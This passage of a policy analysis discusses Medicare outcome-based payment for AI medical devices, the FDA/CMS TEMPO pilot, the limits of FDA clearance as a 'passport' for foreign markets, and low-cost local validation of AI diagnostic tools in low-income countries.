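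Paying only for demonstrated benefit would therefore matter most for the tools that Medicare pays for separately. A company earning several hundred dollars per scan would have a strong reason to run an outcome trial if it would otherwise lose that income. The rule would have almost no effect on a bleed detector used during hospital stays, because Medicare doesn't pay for it separately. CMS would have to offer an extra incentive for those tools, such as a longer add-on payment for products that improve survival.

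CMS would also have to decide which benefits count. If it required every product to reduce deaths, it would stop paying for some useful measuring tools. But companies could qualify without showing that patients recover better if CMS accepted any faster process, as it did for Viz.ai.

### Paying while companies collect evidence

Companies object that they can't afford trials before they have revenue, while insurers and hospitals hesitate to pay for products without evidence. Becaris Publishing describes this as a long-standing problem in digital health, because developers need real-world use to produce outcome data.

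An insurer can break the deadlock by paying for a device temporarily while the company runs a trial. The sums can be manageable. Suppose a trial needs 13,500 patients, roughly enough to detect a fall in deaths from 5% to 4%, and costs only $100 per patient because hospitals already record the outcome. The trial would cost $1.35 million. A temporary payment of $30 per scan would cover that after 45,000 scans.

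Germany has used this approach for health apps since 2020. A maker without full evidence can get a provisional listing for up to a year, which the regulator can extend by another year. Public health insurers pay for the app in the meantime. If the maker fails to show a benefit, the regulator removes the app, as it has done with several. Under a related policy called coverage with evidence development, Medicare pays for a treatment only if patients take part in an approved study or registry.

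The main danger is that temporary payment becomes permanent. Some of Medicare's evidence requirements have lasted more than ten years without a final decision. Once thousands of patients use a product, an insurer that stops paying will face complaints from them, their doctors and the company. The insurer should name the outcome, the comparison group and the deadline before the first payment, and payment should stop automatically if the company misses that deadline.

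### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA and CMS are already testing a version of this idea. TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) is an FDA pilot for digital health devices. It is connected to ACCESS, a CMS payment model whose first participants started in July 2026. The FDA began taking statements of interest in TEMPO on 2 January, more than seven months before the study, so the pilot was not a response to it. TechTarget discussed the pilot and the study together in September.

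In TEMPO, the FDA agrees not to enforce the requirement for authorization while a device is in use within ACCESS. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* sets the main conditions:

- The manufacturer is based in the United States, and the FDA has not already authorized the device for the use in question.
- The device does not present a potential for serious risk, and patients use it as part of outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician.
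- It is for one of four groups of conditions: early heart, kidney and metabolic risks such as high blood pressure; established diabetes, kidney disease or artery disease; chronic muscle and joint pain; and depression or anxiety.

The FDA plans to choose about ten manufacturers per group. It asks candidates to submit patient outcome goals, a plan for analyzing the data, and a timetable for applying for ordinary authorization. Candidates would also propose interim reports, for example every six months.

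Under ACCESS, CMS makes recurring payments to organizations that treat Medicare patients, and full payment depends on how many of those patients reach set targets. pharmaphorum's *Dexcom is first to join FDA/CMS health tech pilot* quotes a supporter who said ACCESS "rewards measurable improvements in patient health rather than individual services". When the FDA selects companies, it considers whether a device fits the outcomes ACCESS measures, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Dexcom Selected as First Manufacturer in FDA's Innovative Digital Health Outcomes Program*.

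Four companies had joined the pilot by 21 August 2026, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. The table's last two columns are inferred from each product's purpose and the study's definitions.

| Company | What the product does | Most obvious outcome | Patient-centered under the study's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Combines glucose readings with AI-driven advice | HbA1c, a blood test of average sugar over about three months | No |
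| Cadence Solutions | Helps clinicians adjust blood pressure drugs | Blood pressure | No |
| Limbic | Delivers cognitive behavioral therapy through an AI voice agent | Symptoms of depression or anxiety | Probably |
| SonderMind | Supports therapy or medication through a phone app | Symptoms of depression or anxiety | Probably |

Blood pressure is a good surrogate because many drug trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. A tool that reliably lowered blood pressure would have much better evidence behind it than a bleed detector with high sensitivity.

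Working out what the device contributed is harder. People often join a program when their condition is at its worst, and some would improve anyway. If 55 of 100 patients reach their blood pressure target, but 35 would have done so with ordinary care, the program accounts for only 20 of the 55. The FDA asks candidates for performance goals but not for a comparison group. CMS has to evaluate ACCESS as a whole, but the evaluation may not isolate the effect of one company's device.

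The pilot also lowers some protections. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in the pilot. The FDA may also choose not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review. To partly offset this, ACCESS participants must get enhanced consent from patients who use a TEMPO device, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*.

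TEMPO can meet only a small part of the demand for outcome evidence. It can take about 40 manufacturers, while the FDA's list had 1,614 devices in September. It excludes devices already authorized for the use in question, so companies cannot use it to fill the gaps the study found. None of its four groups covers emergency imaging, where most of the untested triage software is used. TEMPO is mainly useful as a trial of the policy. If companies deliver convincing data on time, CMS could extend outcome-based payment to other kinds of device.

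### Whether FDA authorization is a passport abroad

Abulibdeh and colleagues call FDA clearance "a de facto passport" for selling AI devices in other countries, including poorer ones. They offer little direct evidence for this. They cite a 2020 article about a database of FDA-authorized AI products, an odd basis for a claim about how foreign regulators decide. Their main example is Watson for Oncology, whose FDA clearance is unconfirmed.

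Singapore and Australia let makers use an FDA authorization to support their applications. India can waive a local clinical study for some devices already on sale in the United States. Regulators call this reliance, and the World Health Organization (WHO) encourages it because a small agency can't repeat every review. Reliance usually shortens a country's own review rather than replacing it, so calling an FDA authorization a "passport" overstates what these rules do. The word may fit better where a country barely regulates software and a private hospital takes the FDA's decision as proof of quality.

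FDA clearance alone does not allow a company to sell a device in the European Union. The device also needs a CE mark, and for most diagnostic software an independent body has to check the application. Japan and China run their own reviews too. Products also move from Europe to the US, such as the Dutch-made Transpara, which Swedish researchers tested in the MASAI trial. The Medical Republic repeated for its Australian readers the claim that FDA clearance is a passport to other markets, but added that in the last few years this was "maybe not so much" true.

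The claim therefore seems partly right for countries with formal reliance rules, plausible for countries with weak regulators, and wrong for Europe. Researchers could test it by looking up a sample of the 1,357 devices in other countries' registers and recording what evidence each regulator accepted.

Where a foreign regulator does rely on a 510(k) clearance, it takes over the same gap in evidence on patient outcomes.

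### Local validation in poorer countries

Abulibdeh and colleagues want the WHO to require local validation and fairness safeguards before companies deploy AI devices internationally. They cite a review of AI projects in low- and middle-income countries that found unreliable performance, poor fit with local ways of working and little information about training data. Weak internet connections and shortages of trained staff can also make an accurate tool useless.

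The WHO can't impose such a requirement on companies, since national governments decide what may be sold, but it does influence buyers. In 2021, for example, it recommended software that looks for tuberculosis on the chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over. The programs give each X-ray a score, and health services choose the score above which a patient gets a laboratory test. The best cutoff depends on the local population, including how many people have had tuberculosis before, so WHO-backed researchers published a guide to setting it locally. Donors who pay for the software could make this kind of check a condition of funding.

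A basic local test can be inexpensive. A hospital can detect a serious loss of accuracy with 100 confirmed cases and 100 clear scans, which a specialist could label in a few days. Countries with similar patients and equipment could share the results. An outcome trial would cost far more, and few health ministries could fund one for every imported device.

Strict rules could do harm where clinics have no specialist. A detector that misses 15% of cases may be much worse than a radiologist but still much better than leaving the X-ray unread. But these clinics also have no radiologist to catch the software's mistakes, so errors are more likely to reach patients. Testing the tool's accuracy quickly before use, then introducing it in stages and comparing clinics with and without it, would address both concerns better than a ban or unchecked imports.
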